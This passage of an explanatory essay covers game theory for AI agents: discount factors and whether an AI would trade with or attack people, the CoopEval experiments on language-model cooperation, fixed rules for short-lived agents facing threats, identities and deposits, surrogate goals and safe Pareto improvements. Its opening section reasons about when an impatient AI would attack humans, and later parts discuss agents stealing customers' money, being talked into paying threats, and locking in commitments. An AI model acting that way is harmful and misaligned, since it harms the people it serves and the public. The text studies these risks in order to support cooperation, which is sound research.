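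Courts can enforce individual exchanges, but keeping the peace still depends on how much both sides value later ones. Suppose trade brings an AI 5 a year, while a successful attack would bring it 50 immediately and nothing afterwards. Trade is worth more if 5/(1 − δ) > 50, which requires a yearly discount factor δ above 0.9. An AI that discounts at 10% a year, with a δ of 0.91, would just keep the peace, while one that discounts at 100% would attack. If the gains from trade grew by 3% a year, the threshold would fall to about 0.87. An AI made impatient so that people could steer it with immediate rewards might therefore be unsuited to a peace that depends on future trade.

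The argument also requires people to have something to sell to the AI. Salib and Goldstein expect this to remain true for longer than many think. Even an AI that did every job better than people might buy some human work, because its own time would be worth more in other jobs. But if it could take what people own and replace their work cheaply, it would gain more from attacking and less from trading. Keeping the peace would then require a more patient AI, or might not be worthwhile for the AI at any discount factor.

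## Contracts, mediators and lasting identities in place of patience

A myopic agent cheats whenever cheating has the higher immediate payoff. But the other players or the agent's owner may be able to change the immediate payoffs or fix the agent's actions in advance. Cooperation then no longer depends on the agent's own discount factor, δ.

### Four mechanisms compared

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of making cooperation worthwhile for language models. The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The prompts told each model to maximise its own points, and every combination of models played together.

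There were four games. The prisoner's dilemma had payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The public goods game had three players with 1 point each and a pot that grew by half. In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each named a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differed, the cheaper seller got the lower price plus 2 and the other got the lower price minus 2. In the trust game, an investor decided whether to hand over more money while a partner decided whether to share the returns.

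The researchers played each game once without any help, and then with one of these mechanisms:

- **Repetition:** The same players meet again with a probability of 0.8 after each round, and they see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** Each player meets a new partner every round and sees that partner's recent record. A fuller version also shows the records of the partner's earlier partners.
- **Mediator:** Players may hand their move to a program that has published its plan. The program chooses a move according to how many players have handed theirs over.
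- **Contract:** Players agree on payments to one another for particular moves. The contract takes effect only if everyone signs.

The models designed the mediators and contracts themselves, then voted on which proposal to use.

Tewolde and colleagues report average payoffs, which are enough to calculate the cooperation rate in two of the games. In their prisoner's dilemma, a cooperative move takes 1 from the player's payoff and adds 2 to the other player's, so the average payoff is 1 plus the share of cooperative moves. In the public goods game, it is 1 plus half that share. The table also shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models captured across all four games. The last column gives the same figure after simulated selection, in which models that scored well became more common.

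| Mechanism | Cooperation, prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation, public goods | Gain captured, all games | Gain captured after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 41% | 17% | 32% | – |
| Reputation, fuller record | 36% | 10% | 23% | – |
| Mediator | 83% | 47% | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 84% | 88% | 80% | 100% |

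Contracts did best, mainly because they worked much better than anything else in three-player games. Selection nearly closed the gap between contracts, mediators and repetition, so the weaker models account for much of the difference.

A player can still do badly under a contract it has signed. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point each player gets when nobody contributes. The average over all models was 1.44. Claude's result varied widely between runs, but Tewolde and colleagues also observe that Claude was sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. None of the four games included a threat, so the results only cover cooperation.

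### The odds of another round

Tewolde and colleagues also varied the continuation probability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models cooperated 86% of the time at 0.7, 77% at 0.8 and 84% at 0.9. Grim trigger can sustain cooperation in this game at any probability of at least 0.5, so all three values were high enough. These similar rates therefore don't show whether the models would have responded to a probability that was too low. Several models in earlier studies did not.

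With reputation, models cooperated most when another round was least likely, the opposite of what theory predicts. When models saw only the partner's record, the cooperation rate was 54% at a 0.7 probability of another round, 41% at 0.8 and 32% at 0.9. With the fuller record, the rates were 47%, 36% and 41%.

The averaging method may explain part of this. The researchers weighted each round by the chance that play would reach it, so the first round counts for about 30% of the result when the continuation probability is 0.7 and about 10% when it is 0.9. Under reputation, the models cooperated more with partners who had no record yet than with partners who had just cooperated. A lower continuation probability gives early rounds more weight, so it would raise the measured cooperation rate even if the models behaved the same way at every probability.

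### Why a contract needs no later rounds

In the usual prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a contract could require each player to pay the other 3 if the other cooperates. If both cooperate, the payments cancel out. If only one does, the cooperator gets 0 + 3 = 3 and the defector keeps 5 − 3 = 2.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **Defect** | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

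Under the contract, cooperating earns more in the current round whatever the other player does, so even an agent with δ = 0 cooperates. The agent also has a reason to sign if it expects the other player to sign, because the contract raises its payoff from 1 to 3. Tewolde and colleagues prove that a large enough payment has this effect in any game where some outcome is better for everyone than an equilibrium of the original game.

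A mediator can achieve the same result without payments. Suppose players can let it move for them, and it cooperates for both if both delegate but defects for a player who delegates alone. Delegating then earns 3 instead of 1 if the other player also delegates, and never earns less than defecting. The proof for repetition and the fuller version of reputation, by contrast, requires a high enough continuation probability. Under every mechanism, everyone defecting is still an equilibrium, since nobody gains by being the only one to sign a contract.

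A contract removes the need for patience only if the payment comes soon enough for the agent to care about it. Suppose a court fines an agent ten rounds after it cheats. If cheating gains the agent 2, then at δ = 0.5 the fine must exceed 2,048 to deter it, and at δ = 0 no fine is large enough.

Someone also has to enforce the contract. Under ERC-8183, a standard proposed in February 2026 for the Ethereum blockchain, the client puts the payment for a task into escrow, and an evaluator decides whether to pay the worker or refund the client. The evaluator needs its own reason to judge honestly, such as the prospect of later business, so the arrangement may still depend on the evaluator's patience.

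### When the company is more patient than its agent

An agent and its principal, the person or company it acts for, can have different time horizons. A company's agents may each last for a single session and care about nothing afterwards, while the company has a reputation to protect for years. The company can give all its agents a fixed rule, such as never paying a ransom.

In the earlier example, a new threatener appears every round, demands 10 and immediately does a harm of 40 if the target refuses. Here, a new agent handles each demand, and a myopic agent left to decide for itself pays. The table shows how much a company with a δ of 0.9 loses under different policies if threateners stop once they believe that its agents never pay.

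| Policy | Total cost to the company |
|---|---|
| Each agent decides for itself | 100 |
| Never pay, and threateners can verify the rule in advance | 0 |
| Never pay, and one refusal convinces threateners | 40 |
| Never pay, and it takes three refusals to convince them | 108 |
| Never pay, but nobody ever believes it | 400 |

With the rule, agents that give the future no weight refuse just as a patient target would. But each agent that receives a demand has to accept a loss of 30 in its only session, so the agents must be willing to follow the rule even when they lose by it. The rule also leads to large losses if threateners can't verify it and are slow to learn, and it doesn't deter a threatener who profits from doing the harm.

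A company can support cooperation in the same way, by telling its agents to cooperate with each firm until it cheats one of them. This is grim trigger at the level of the company, so the company's δ, rather than each agent's, has to be at least 0.5.

The rule also fails if someone can talk an agent out of it. Suppose a clever story persuades one agent in twenty to pay, and the threatener is bluffing, so it loses nothing when an agent refuses. After each refusal, it can start a new session with an agent that doesn't remember the last attempt. After twenty sessions, there is a 64% chance that at least one agent has paid. A company can prevent this by giving its agents no access to the money, though threateners may then approach the company itself.

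Language models can react erratically to threats. In preliminary tests, *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) found that some models tended never to give in. Others gave in even to pointless threats, and strong models often gave in to these as readily as to harmful ones. Before relying on a rule, a company would therefore need to test how well its agents keep to it.

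### Why records need lasting names

A company's record helps it only if others can tell which agents belong to it. Likewise, a record of cheating doesn't deter an agent that can return under a new name.

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) calculated how much cooperation players can sustain when new names are free. In their model, randomly paired players play a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1. After each round, a fraction α of the players leave for good and newcomers replace them. The players don't discount, but the chance of staying, 1 − α, acts as a discount factor.

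If names are permanent and at most half the players leave each round, everyone can cooperate. Players cooperate by default and defect for one round against anyone who broke this rule in the previous round. If players can change names freely, a cheater can avoid this punishment by returning as a newcomer. The community could respond to any cheating by defecting forever, but then a single mistake or one malicious player would end all cooperation.

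A sturdier solution is to make newcomers pay dues. A newcomer cooperates with established players, who sometimes defect on it, so starting again under a new name costs more than cheating gains. In a large population where mistakes are rare, the average payoff per round is about

1 − α/(2 − α),

which is 0.95 if a tenth of the players leave each round and 0.89 if a fifth do. Friedman and Resnick prove that, for α below 0.3, no equilibrium does significantly better. Each player loses a little over half a point during its lifetime, however long that is, so the loss per round is larger for players that leave sooner.

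Dues also require patience. A myopic newcomer won't cooperate with a partner who is about to defect on it, because cooperating would mean giving up 1 now for better treatment later. Its principal would have to order it to cooperate, or pay an entry fee on its behalf. But when some participants are much richer than others, a fee large enough to deter the rich from cheating may keep the poor out.

Friedman and Resnick therefore propose "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers. An intermediary checks each person's real identity and certifies one pseudonym per community. A cryptographic technique protects people's privacy by keeping the intermediary from learning which pseudonym it has certified. Players defect against anyone without a certificate, and a cheat can't get a second one in the same community.

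### Names and deposits for AI agents

Current proposals for AI agents supply parts of such a system. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) would give every sub-agent its own identifier, with a verifiable link to the agent that created it, so a company's short-lived agents could add to a single record. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) favours identifiers that agents generate cryptographically. These are unique without any central provider, but an owner could still create a thousand of them.

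The link from an agent to an accountable person or company is the least developed part. *Agentic Communication Networks* (2026) lists it among the problems that still need research, and *AI Identity* (2026) finds no technical standard that covers the whole process of delegating authority to agents. ERC-8004, another proposed Ethereum standard, provides public registries of agents and of feedback on them. But Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) point out in *Tempting the Agent* that it doesn't tie an agent's identity to a verified owner.

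Gatta and colleagues study what a deposit can do when owners can cheaply give their agents new names. Suppose an agent handles $100 of customers' money. It can earn a $5 fee honestly, or steal $60 and spend $10 to restart under a new name. A myopic agent steals, because theft nets $50 and honest work earns $5. If stealing also forfeits a deposit of more than $45, honest work pays more immediately. The deposit must be slightly larger if tying up the money has a cost, because that cost reduces the profit from honest work.

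Without a large enough deposit, a good reputation can increase an agent's temptation to cheat. It gives the agent more future business to lose, but it also brings in more money to steal. Gatta and colleagues derive conditions under which the second effect is stronger. They also find that, other things being equal, an agent has less reason to cheat if it would then have to start again from nothing than if it would keep its old name with a bad review added. A register that preserves most of an agent's earlier credit after a theft therefore deters cheating less.

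### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal makes a threat less harmful if someone carries it out, whereas the devices described so far aim to prevent cheating or deter threats. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the name in a 2017 blog post. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann compares such a goal to a honeypot that attracts threats away from what the agent originally cared about.

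In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless Bob's AI agent withdraws from a local market. Bob has told the agent to mind Alice burning $100 of her own money as much as it minds the advertisements. Alice can therefore threaten to burn the money instead, at the same cost to her and with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and she burns the money, Bob loses nothing.

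The surrogate goal doesn't make the agent any better at resisting threats. Suppose a threatener demands 10 and threatens a harm of 40, and the agent refuses one time in five. If the threatener always carries out the threat after a refusal, the principal loses 16 on average, 8 in payments and 8 in harm. If every threat targets the surrogate goal, the principal still loses 8 in payments but suffers none of the harm.

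For this to work, the agent must respond to both threats in the same way, and the threatener must believe that it does. The agent also shouldn't pursue the surrogate goal at other times, for example by campaigning against an artist who burns banknotes. The agent doesn't need to be patient, but if the advertisements would take a month to do harm and Alice could burn the money today, an impatient agent would have to treat the burning as if it were also a month away. Otherwise it would give in to the surrogate threat more often than to the real one.

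Alice has no reason to switch threats, since both work equally well. Bob could make the agent slightly less willing to give in to threats of real harm, but this could backfire if Alice doesn't know about the surrogate goal. Baumann adds in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that usually neither side knows exactly how attractive different threats are to the other, which makes it hard to design a surrogate that the threatener will prefer.

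Oesterheld and colleagues tested several ways of giving language models a surrogate goal, using 101 scenarios that each contained a harmful threat and an equally costly surrogate threat to burn money. One method uses three prompts. The first asks the model whether the message contains a surrogate threat, the second asks it to rewrite any such threat as the corresponding harmful one, and the third asks it to respond to the rewritten version. The model therefore responds without seeing that the original threat was only to burn money.

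This three-prompt method worked about as well as extra training on examples, and both did much better than explaining the surrogate goal in a prompt. The three-prompt method also had the fewest side effects. The models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are now old, but the method could work with any model that can reliably recognise and translate the threats.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to a game that leave every player at least as well off as they would have been in the original game, however they would have played it. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken, a game in which two players each dare or swerve.

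| Choices | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

A player who expects the other to swerve expects a payoff of 5, and so would refuse to toss a coin for who swerves, which is worth 3 to each player on average. The new game avoids this disagreement. Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players' incentives are unchanged and they should make the same choices. Whatever those choices are, neither player does worse than in the original game.

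To produce the new payoffs, each player writes down "dare" or "swerve", and both bind themselves to actions that depend on what they wrote. The original game also lets the second player concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0. The second player would never normally concede, because swerving is always better for it. But if the first player writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes and the first pays it 3, which leaves them with 5 and 3. If both write "dare", they hold a lottery with a 5 in 12 chance of the crash, and otherwise both swerve.

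*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes a similar arrangement in software. If two programs would otherwise clash, they switch to an outcome that is better for both.

The players of the new Chicken game need a way to bind themselves jointly and to make payments, and they must expect each other to play it as they would have played the original. They play only once, so the discount factor doesn't matter.

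### Binding an agent to a threat

A device that makes promises reliable can also make threats credible. In the earlier example, Alice can press a button that destroys Bob's $10,000 at a cost of $500 to her, and she demands $1,000. Once Bob has refused, she has no reason to press it. But if she has signed a contract to pay a third party $2,000 if Bob refuses and she doesn't press the button, then after a refusal pressing costs her $500 and not pressing costs her $2,000. Even a completely myopic Alice would press it. If Bob pays, the contract costs her nothing.

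Bob can bind himself too, by giving his agent a rule never to pay. The table shows the results, with Alice's gain or loss first.

| | Bob's agent is free to pay | Bob's agent can't pay |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice is free to hold back** | $0, $0 | $0, $0 |
| **Alice has bound herself to press** | $1,000, −$1,000 | −$500, −$10,000 |

Whoever commits first, and proves it to the other in time, gets the better outcome. If Bob's rule is already public, Alice has no reason to sign her contract. If her contract comes first, Bob does better to leave his agent free to pay. The worst outcome occurs when both commit before either has seen what the other has done. More patience wouldn't help at that point, because neither side has a choice left to make.

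*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes the same danger in bargaining. Two AI systems each bind a successor to demand 60% of a disputed resource. Verifying a commitment takes time, so each learns of the other's only after making its own. A surrogate goal could reduce the harm from such a clash. If Bob's agent minded Alice destroying $500 of her own money as much as it minded the button, Alice could commit to doing that instead, and a refusal would not harm Bob.

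But the parties can use such a device only if their earlier commitments allow it. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* warns that AI systems, or the people overseeing them, might lock in commitments that rule out safe Pareto improvements. It therefore favours developing cooperative forms of commitment before those that could make conflict worse.
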